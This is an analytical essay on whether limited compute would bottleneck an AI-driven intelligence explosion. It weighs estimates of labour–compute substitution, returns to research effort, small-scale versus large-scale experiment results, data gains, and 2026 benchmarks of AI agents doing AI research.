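Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that at this value a takeoff would end before software had become ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, could not work out where the tenfold limit came from. In his reconstruction, progress could never exceed six times today's pace, and would slow down as it neared that limit. He had heard that other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

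Davidson gives seven reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. The one he considers most important is that companies could take the route to better AI that is least limited by compute, which is the route with the highest ρ in the formula. But the routes that need the least compute may also have the least room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already reaches 50% of the chip's possible speed, better code can at most double the speed.

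His next reason is that the ceilings are implausibly low. He imagines adding trillions of superintelligent researchers to today's companies, and cannot believe that progress would speed up less than tenfold. Even a limit of 30 seems doubtful to him, which is why he thinks ρ is above −0.2. AI researchers can run experiments at a smaller scale, but a washing-machine factory has no comparable option, so he would expect figures from manufacturing to overstate the bottleneck. His view of the ceilings is an intuition, formed partly by talking to AI researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

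The third reason is that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. In the formula, doubling efficiency doubles both inputs, because the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments. Progress then doubles in speed whatever the value of ρ, and the ceiling disappears. Sceptics reply that only near-frontier experiments count, such as those using 1% of a company's compute. If so, the number of experiments stays fixed and the ceiling returns.

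Davidson answers that the supply of near-frontier experiments fell over the past decade without slowing progress. This rules out a strict bottleneck only if the supply fell a lot, and he gives no figure. Suppose ρ is −0.4 and research labour grew tenfold. If the number of near-frontier experiments halved, the formula implies that progress would still have sped up by almost half. If the number fell to a tenth, progress would have slowed to about 40% of its old pace.

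The other four reasons are, in his order:

- **Smarter and faster researchers.** Economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. That is more than unlimited ordinary labour could achieve at a ρ of −0.4, though it rests on eight guesses.
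- **Extrapolation.** In the data behind the estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold. With α at 0.5, doubling labour alone speeds output up by 41% if ρ is 0, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 38% if it is −0.4. Output data from such a narrow range can hardly tell apart values of ρ that imply no ceiling, a ceiling of 32 and a ceiling below 6.
- **Time to adapt.** Estimates over longer periods come out closer to 0, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
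- **Messy data.** Economic estimates of ρ are hard to get right in any field.

Davidson mentions an extreme case of adapting, in which researchers simulate experiments in their heads, but accepts that this is impractical. Automated researchers think on chips, so their simulations would draw on the same fixed stock of compute and would probably use more of it than the experiments themselves.

He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the difference within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Going by the table, the difference seems to matter sooner. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if it is −0.2. Forethought's simulated company starts with 900 times its human labour, so its rate of progress would differ about threefold between these two values from the start.

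### Returns to research effort

Software keeps improving even after research effort reaches a ceiling, because research at a constant pace still produces improvements. The speed of improvement depends on the returns to research effort, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Once effort stops rising, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the one before, so the takeoff slows down even if returns are good. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last if r is 1, and about 1.4 times as long if r is 2.

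In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out when this happens. They write the growth of software efficiency A as

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

where F is the formula for combining compute and labour, and θ is a constant. A φ below 1 means that proportional improvements get harder to find as software gets better, and a λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. In these terms r = λ/(1 − φ). Once AI can do the research, L grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. The condition for a takeoff then depends on the elasticity of substitution:

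- **Above 1:** r must be greater than 1.
- **Exactly 1:** r multiplied by labour's weight must be greater than 1. With equal weights, r must be greater than 2.
- **Below 1:** φ must be greater than 1, so ideas must get easier to find. Human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

These models hold the compute for experiments fixed. If better software also multiplied the number of useful experiments, as in Davidson's third reason, A would multiply both inputs, and an r above 1 would be enough whatever the elasticity. So whether experiments come to need less compute matters as much as ρ.

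Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Karthik Tadepalli collects other published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own for the efficiency of running finished models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, by another method | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
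| Running finished models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central estimates are above 1, and none reaches 2. If they measure the return to labour and compute together, they support a takeoff when experiments come to need less compute along with everything else. They are evidence against one when compute has half the weight and experiments still need as much compute as before. Davidson thinks returns are comfortably high enough for a takeoff when ρ is 0. On these estimates, that is true only if experiments come to need less compute or compute has less than half the weight.

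### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to replace the figure from factories with one from AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They could not observe how fast research went, so they inferred the elasticity from spending. A company that minimizes its research costs will buy more of an input when it gets cheaper, changing its mix a lot if the inputs replace each other easily and hardly at all if they don't.

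Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies' compute per employee rose by an even larger proportion. The resulting elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, labour replaces compute so easily that a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research output.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the input from compute to the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could pay for, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could do little without them. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. This elasticity cannot be negative in theory, so the natural reading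 is zero, which means that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The choice between the two versions depends on which experiments count, and poker and esports suggest different answers. Brown and Sandholm showed in miniature poker games that unsafe re-solving was dangerous, and this also held in the full game. Such an experiment needs the same amount of compute however large the final program becomes, so cheaper compute allows more of them. In Dota 2, training on more heroes looked only slightly slower in a short experiment, but a full-scale run with up to 25 heroes gave disappointing results. If AI research is like Dota 2, the useful experiments grow with the largest training runs, and cheaper compute goes into making each one bigger.

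Whitfill and Wu add a factor x to allow for learning from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. They note that a fixed x changes neither the estimate nor the condition for a takeoff. Researchers would therefore have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, because a single advance, however large, would not be enough.

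The data can't settle the matter, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is that ratio, so it never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. With the ratio fixed, relative prices can only explain differences in the number of staff. The −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a 1% rise in wages relative to compute went with 0.1% more employees, which is hardly evidence about experiments.

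The same assumption weakens their main argument for the frontier version. They argue that adding training compute to the regression should not change its result if the simple version is right, but the result does change. However, they calculate research compute as training compute divided by three, so they were adding part of the quantity they wanted to explain.

The simple version has better data, but its result is also uncertain. Using only the years from 2020, the elasticity is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate fell to 0.89. That is below the dividing line of 1, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar. It corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of around 300 times today's pace. That is within Davidson's range, and high enough that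 a takeoff could speed up research a great deal before reaching it.

### Models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value of ρ. They show that progress accelerates on fixed inputs if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

1. the returns to research effort;
2. how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable;
3. how much more capable models become when software improves.

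They set the returns at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, on which a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. Acceleration then requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the recent past is 9%, which they think is rising. But that estimate takes Anthropic engineers' report of a fourfold productivity gain at face value, which they think is too generous.

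A shortage of experiment compute would affect this model through the 9%. As labour became abundant relative to experiments, each further gain in ability would add less to research effort, and ρ would determine how quickly that effect shrank. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists behind the paper, presented it in July 2026 in a note for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). They describe the calibration as very loose and do not think the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is strong enough to rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

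Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the ones that only humans can do limit total research output. That limit rises as the human share shrinks, to about 6 times the human-only level with half the tasks automated and about 370 times with 90% automated. A negative ρ therefore need not prevent a takeoff if the work that depends on the scarce input keeps shrinking.

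He measures capability by the length of task that AI models can complete, which METR found had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes just under half of the growth in task length to software, since more training compute also contributed. A takeoff requires the returns to both capability and efficiency to be above 1, and his baseline values are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

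To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges spanning the published evidence, and 49% of them produced a takeoff. He warns that this figure is not the probability of a takeoff. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced a takeoff, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Of his four sources, the one with the lowest estimate counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of training. Using that source alone would give an efficiency return of about 0.1.

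Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. If experiments are another complement to thinking, adding them could only lower the 49% frequency of takeoffs. The model also leaves out AI researchers with better judgement than any human, and including them could make takeoffs more common.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, question whether to treat labour as a single quantity. They compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. If agents can reach 40% of the possible improvements, the other 60% will remain until a more capable model or a human finds them, however many agents a company runs. Progress comes in jumps, one for each new generation of models. It becomes self-sustaining only if each doubling of the task length that agents can handle leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation.

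Cunningham and Shetty leave experiment compute out of their model and treat its importance as an open question. Their argument still matters for the dispute because a takeoff that stalled for lack of able researchers would look much like one that stalled for lack of chips, though extra chips would help only in the second case.

### What games can contribute to an estimate of ρ

Estimating ρ requires cases in which labour and compute varied separately and someone measured the speed of progress. The poker and esports projects are poorly suited to this. Their developers published compute figures, sometimes to the nearest hundred core hours, but very little about hours of human work, and each project had one team with one budget.

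Pluribus is evidence that a few people can greatly raise A, the efficiency of software, but that is compatible with any value of ρ. A field can contain ideas that save huge amounts of compute even if there is a limit on how much faster a thousand times as many researchers would find them. Safe re-solving went unused for three years, which suggests that the first few extra researchers would have been valuable, but the formula predicts nearly the same benefit from them whether ρ is 0 or −0.4.

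OpenAI's surgery on its Dota 2 program is a clearer case of labour replacing compute, because it avoided restarting the training after each change. But it could save at most the compute that the restarts would have used.

Chess is the only game in Tadepalli's list of returns, and its estimate of 0.83 is the lowest. If that estimate is right, chess software would have run into diminishing returns even if automated programmers had multiplied as fast as the software improved. But the range reaches 1.12, and the estimate is of r, which doesn't measure how well programmers could have replaced compute.

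Games could contribute more through new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, and suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. An even cheaper option they propose is to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers could help to estimate α, but estimating ρ would require managers to tell a 41% speed-up from a 38% one.

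A poker version could cover a much wider range. A researcher could repeat Li and colleagues' automated search for a better regret-learning rule, keeping the compute for running the tiny test games fixed while varying AI labour from one to a thousand times its starting level. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour should speed up progress about 32 times if ρ is 0, 10 times if it is −0.2 and 5 times if it is −0.4. These outcomes would be easy to tell apart. The experiment would estimate ρ for poker research, where a tiny game is a good stand-in for a large one. The same experiment on language models would be informative only if small training runs are good stand-ins for the largest.

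## Whether better methods show themselves in small experiments

A small training run is a good substitute for a large one if the same method does best in both. Since 2025, three groups have tested this by training small language models with and without the improvements of the past decade. All three measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

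Suppose a company's old method takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train a model to a certain accuracy at predicting text, and a new method takes 2 × 10¹⁸. The gain is 6/2, or 3. If the gain is still 3 in a run a thousand times larger, the company needed only the small test. If it is 30 in the larger run, the improvement is scale-dependent. The small test understated it tenfold, but the company would have adopted the method anyway. If the gain is 0.7 in the small run and 30 in the large one, a company that relied on the small test would have rejected a very good method.

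### The Chicago experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted improvements to language models into two classes. Compute-independent improvements help about equally at every scale. Compute-dependent ones do little good, or even harm, in small runs and pay off in larger ones. The group, at the University of Chicago, tested five improvements on scaled-down copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. (A member of the group, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the size as 165 million.)

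Each run lasted 50,000 training steps. The researchers measured how well the unmodified model predicted text at the end, then counted the steps a modified model needed to match it. With three of the improvements combined, the smaller model needed about 14,400 steps, a 3.48-fold gain.

| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
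| Rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run the same calculation on a chip) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory by sharing part of the calculation) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some of the earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two rows fit the compute-dependent pattern, since both changes hurt the smaller model and had almost no net effect on the larger one. The compute-independent class fits less well, because the combined gain roughly halved when the model only doubled in size. The runs may have been too short to give stable figures, since a full-size version of this model trains for about 600,000 steps, twelve times as many.

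The results for the larger model also conflict with one another. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower error than the unmodified model, so the study's formula should give each a gain above 1. If the reported errors are correct, sparse attention already helped at 110 million parameters.

Josephson credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of all gains, and concludes that a takeoff would be harder than it might seem. But the Chicago group did not test the transformer, and took its own range of 20 to 50 from the translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced it. Those results show a large advantage in a run that AI companies would now consider tiny. In one comparison, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The transformer's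 run used about a six-hundredth of GPT-2's training compute, and one Nvidia H100 chip at top speed could do it in an hour.

The study has other limits, most of which Josephson acknowledges. The group classified improvements partly by which published models had adopted them. They measured only how well models predict text and left out reinforcement learning and the other training that follows pretraining.

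### How the transformer's advantage grew

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the transformer directly. They compared it with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained both kinds with at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Loss, a score for prediction errors, fell along a smooth curve as compute C rose:

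loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the transformer's removable error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%.

To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's gain therefore grows in proportion to C^0.39, which means it increases about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in compute. The measured gains are close to this trend, at 6.3 with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

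Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to about 10²³ FLOP, their estimate of the largest runs in 2025, and got a total gain of 21,400-fold. This figure covers every improvement in the study, though people often quote it as the transformer's advantage. Switching to the transformer accounts for a factor of 846, dividing compute better between model size and training data for nearly 10, and everything else for about 2.5.

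The extrapolation is weak. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to assume that the trend would continue for another six factors of ten, which Epoch AI calls "heroically extrapolating". A small error in the slopes compounds over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues first estimated a total gain of 6,930 for the largest runs of 2023, then 3,360 in a later version of the paper. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% wider or narrower, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 if the curve still had to pass through the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if it did not.

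The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning to scale up transformers but have published very little on scaling up LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a longer search for good settings might narrow the gap.

The total is therefore a poor measure of past progress. A company choosing between the two designs would need far less precision, because the transformer is better throughout even the widest of these ranges.

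### Improvements that small tests can find

The transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 at top speed does in one second. Someone who ran a few tests of increasing size would also have seen the gap widening, and so would have had good reason to try a larger run. Sceptics often treat scale-dependence as evidence that researchers need large runs to find better methods, but that doesn't follow from the transformer's case.

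A gain of 6.3 is still easy to miss if the new design is badly set up. Gundlach and colleagues report that turning off a feature called dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, that has about the same effect as using eight times the compute, which is more than the transformer's advantage at this scale. A well-tuned LSTM could therefore have beaten a poorly tuned transformer.

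James Tillman makes a similar point in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026). A new idea has to beat a well-tuned rival, which gets easier at larger scale if the idea's advantage grows. He thinks even an awful transformer would be obviously better than an LSTM today. On this view, compute can make up for poor judgement. Good judgement should also make up for limited compute to some extent, and automated researchers could do a great deal of careful tuning on runs that take seconds.

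The small-scale result may depend on the task. Sanderson and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of speech models as evidence that LSTMs are more efficient than transformers at small scale. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, also cites it as showing that LSTMs can do better on some tasks. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that transformers improve faster with scale. Both readings can be right if transformers start behind LSTMs in speech and overtake them at larger scale.

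### Improvements that small tests miss

The clearest case of a hidden improvement is the better division of compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and less on more data. DeepMind's later work on its Chinchilla model showed that the two should grow equally. Taking DeepMind's result as exact, Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to its recipe. The gain is a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.0 at 10¹⁹ and 7 at 10²³. The two recipes happen to agree at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a comparison at that scale would have found no difference.

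Later researchers traced OpenAI's mistake partly to the small size of its test models. They also found that the team had left some parameters out of its count and had used a warm-up period of fixed length, two errors unrelated to scale. Better experiments of the same size might have avoided part of the mistake.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also hidden at first, since it did nothing useful for DeepSeek's smaller models.

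Mixture-of-experts, a design that divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each word, is harder to classify. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it because it is difficult to build and measure at small scale, so they took a gain of 2 from other papers. Tillman cites two estimates, 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7 at 10²². In both papers the gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size, and neither figure shows whether a very small test would have revealed it.

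Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. These ideas waste compute because a company has to do larger runs to rule them out. OpenAI had the same problem when it added heroes in Dota 2. Nobody has published how often this happens in language-model research.

Josephson agrees with Davidson that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments, but replies that "small" experiments are now much larger than they used to be. Experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are small only compared with a run like GPT-4's, and he suspects they are big enough to identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier runs.

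Even if this reply is correct, the argument still partly holds. At top speed, a hundred H100s could do GPT-2's whole training run more than four times in a day. A day's compute would also be enough to detect OpenAI's mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training data, since correcting it gives about a threefold gain at that scale. A company that stopped buying chips today could therefore still run many experiments large enough to reveal the transformer's advantage or the Chinchilla result. It is less certain that the company could find the next such improvement, because that one might appear only in much larger runs.

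### Progress that came from more compute

Even when researchers can find every improvement with little compute, a takeoff faces a separate problem because some improvements help more at larger scale. Part of the transformer's gain came from running it at ever larger scale, and that part stops growing when the number of chips stops growing.

Tillman uses the figures from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how large that part was. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when measured at the growing size of training runs, doubling about every 7 months. With every run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the switch to the transformer. Four later changes to the transformer's design together raised efficiency only 1.33-fold, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 3.43-fold.

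Economic estimates of the returns to research effort generally credit researchers with all measured progress, which Epoch AI argues makes the estimates too high. It also argues that assuming software improves threefold a year makes them too low. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Epoch AI is unsure of the net effect of these two corrections, though it now thinks a takeoff is less likely than it did before.

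Tillman also describes how scale-dependence could favour a takeoff. Each increase in compute may make it possible to use ideas that did not work at smaller scales. If companies stop adding chips just after a large increase, automated researchers could explore ideas that hardly anyone has tried. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what they might find. This is possible, but the evidence for it is modest, since Gundlach and colleagues found just two large scale-dependent improvements in the past eight years.

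### Gains from better data

Algorithms may not be the main source of progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data deserves most of the credit. He partly credits data even for the success of reinforcement learning, because models first had to become good enough to get some answers right.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* tests this with an experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets instead of on text prediction, because the text varied. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, about three hours on one H100 at top speed, better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of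 3.7.

Improvements in data and recipes together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gain would take about 25 years, so achieving it in one year would require progress about 25 times as fast, compared with 10.5 times as fast if the usual rate were threefold a year. But 1.57 is probably too low for AI progress overall, because the experiment didn't include synthetic data, reinforcement learning or any gains that appear only at larger scale.

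If data is the main source of gains, automated researchers may be well placed to find more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that they could test many changes to training data by training models on different versions and comparing the results. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) adds that public data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. Patel's whole experiment used at most about $100,000 of computing.

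Small tests probably overstate the value of better data. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything. Tillman cites a paper that found filtering data helped at small scale but did harm with enough compute. Small tests may therefore lead researchers to put too much effort into data and too little into network design.

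Some data gains also depend on an existing larger model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute that trained the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, so a company could run more automated researchers on the same chips, but it does not by itself improve the best model. Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), expects data shortages to slow a takeoff but not stop it.

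### Whether the transformer could have come earlier

Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports this claim from conversations about an essay that Douglas has not finished. Many researchers had already identified attention, the transformer's central operation, as a way to train on more chips in parallel and to connect distant parts of a text.

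The claim is plausible on compute grounds, since the transformer's advantage appears in runs that take seconds on a modern chip. If it is true, the field lacked an idea rather than chips, as poker AI did before anyone used safe re-solving. With more researchers, the field might then have found the transformer sooner.

This is still weak evidence, because Douglas knows which combination of parts worked. A researcher in 2015 would have had to find that combination from many, along with settings that let it train properly. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with an older learning rule unless they processed the text in small batches. A researcher who chose the wrong settings might have blamed the transformer's design.

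Tillman and Davidson discussed these questions in November 2026, in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Forethought's summary describes the transformer and mixture-of-experts as breakthroughs that "only pay off at large scale", a stronger claim than the measured gain of 6.3 in very small runs supports. They also discussed why the evidence that could settle the dispute is held inside AI companies, and the case for publishing it. The most useful records would show how each idea performed in small runs and then in large ones, including the ideas that companies dropped. Researchers could then calculate how often a small test identifies the right method, and how large a test must be for its result to hold at larger scale.

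## What automated AI research has achieved so far

The poker argument relies on the assumption that automated researchers could find ideas that save compute, and the esports argument on the assumption that they could not make up for a shortage of experiments by reasoning. Four tests from 2026 are relevant to both assumptions. Each examined AI agents doing AI research. These agents are language models that write and run code for hours or days without help.

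In April, METR (2026) classified the records in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, some of which AI agents had helped set. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two papers that were not yet published. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method.

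| Test | Task | Compute for experiments | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible | Not disclosed | Records set by people alone | AI shares credit for 4 of 77 records, none based on a deep idea |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer the questions of two unpublished papers in six days | Credits for graphics processors, plus $3,000 for running the agent | The papers' authors, acting as reviewers | Both rejected |
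| Jaffe and Sherburn | Design experiments for eight AI research tasks | 40 hours on one H100 chip per attempt | The best attempt by a human expert on each task | Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a better way to train a finished model further | 3,000 chip-hours per model | A recent human method that the models had not seen | 15% and 2% of its gain |

### Records won by many trials

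METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to minimize the time it takes eight H100 chips to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict text to a set accuracy. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Minor ideas, such as tuning a setting or adopting someone else's library, and moderately difficult adaptations together made training about 21 times as fast. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5. This fits Hanson's view that most value comes from many small improvements.

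All four records with an AI contributor also credit a human. One AI system found that the compiled code ignored a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep but found them similar to recent human records, so these four cases cannot show that agents are less original than people. The contest fixes the chips for the winning run but does not limit the trials before it. The teams did not disclose how much compute their agents used or how many attempts failed.

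Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a similar case. For two weeks in spring 2026, two coding agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. They could change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters) and some related settings. They cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 10,000 runs and about 14,000 hours on H200 chips.

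A 2% gain took roughly 10,000 times the compute of an average run. That is a much worse return than for Pluribus, whose experiments used at most about 1,000 times its final-run compute and led to a far larger saving. The agents beat the human record by running many trials, and a fixed stock of chips would limit how many they could run. However, nobody recorded how many trials the human record took, and after two years of work on the contest, people may have needed at least as much compute to find each improvement.

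Prime Intellect later tested 18 models in runs of up to eight days on eight H200s, or up to about 1,500 chip-hours per run. It reported that agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they paid too much attention to existing entries. The company is also not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would work in full-size training.

### Getting more from each experiment

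Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to holding compute fixed while changing only the researcher. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, the same one in every attempt, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time. The 24 human experts, at least two for each task, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They included people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia.

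The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier relative to the best expert attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 |

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then. Advocates of a takeoff predicted this kind of gain.

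The 40 hours do not include the compute that the model uses to think. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, counting chip time at $2.50 an hour. If it used all 40 chip-hours, they cost $100, which leaves about $180 for running the researcher, the coding agent and the programs that monitored them. A multiplier of 2.3 saves about 23 of the 40 chip-hours, worth $57. On a fixed stock of chips, thinking uses compute that could go to experiments, and at these prices it would take more compute than it saved. The comparison is rough, because prices for using a model include the seller's margin, and the experts' attempts also used the coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that a small change could cut the researcher's share of the cost about fivefold. Thinking would cost even less relative to larger experiments, since planning them need not take more words.

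They also tested whether more thinking can replace experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its total cost rose 53%, and its compute efficiency rose 1.38-fold, with an interval of 0.86 to 2.18 that includes no change.

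A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and the scores of earlier ones. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between repeated runs keeps the error from falling below about 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by about October 2030. Most of these experiments were variations on others in the same attempt, so the test is weak evidence of whether models can predict if a new kind of network will work.

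Needing fewer experiments can't sustain a takeoff by itself, since on OpenAI's 2024 budget even perfect foresight would have gained only about a factor of ten. A multiplier that starts at 2.3 and doubles every three months reaches 10 in a little over six months. After that, progress would depend on finding better methods, and the test's nearest measure of this is the final score a model reaches with its whole budget. Final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The two trends aren't directly comparable, because doubling a score is not the same as doubling efficiency, but the recent acceleration is in how quickly models match the experts, not in their final scores.

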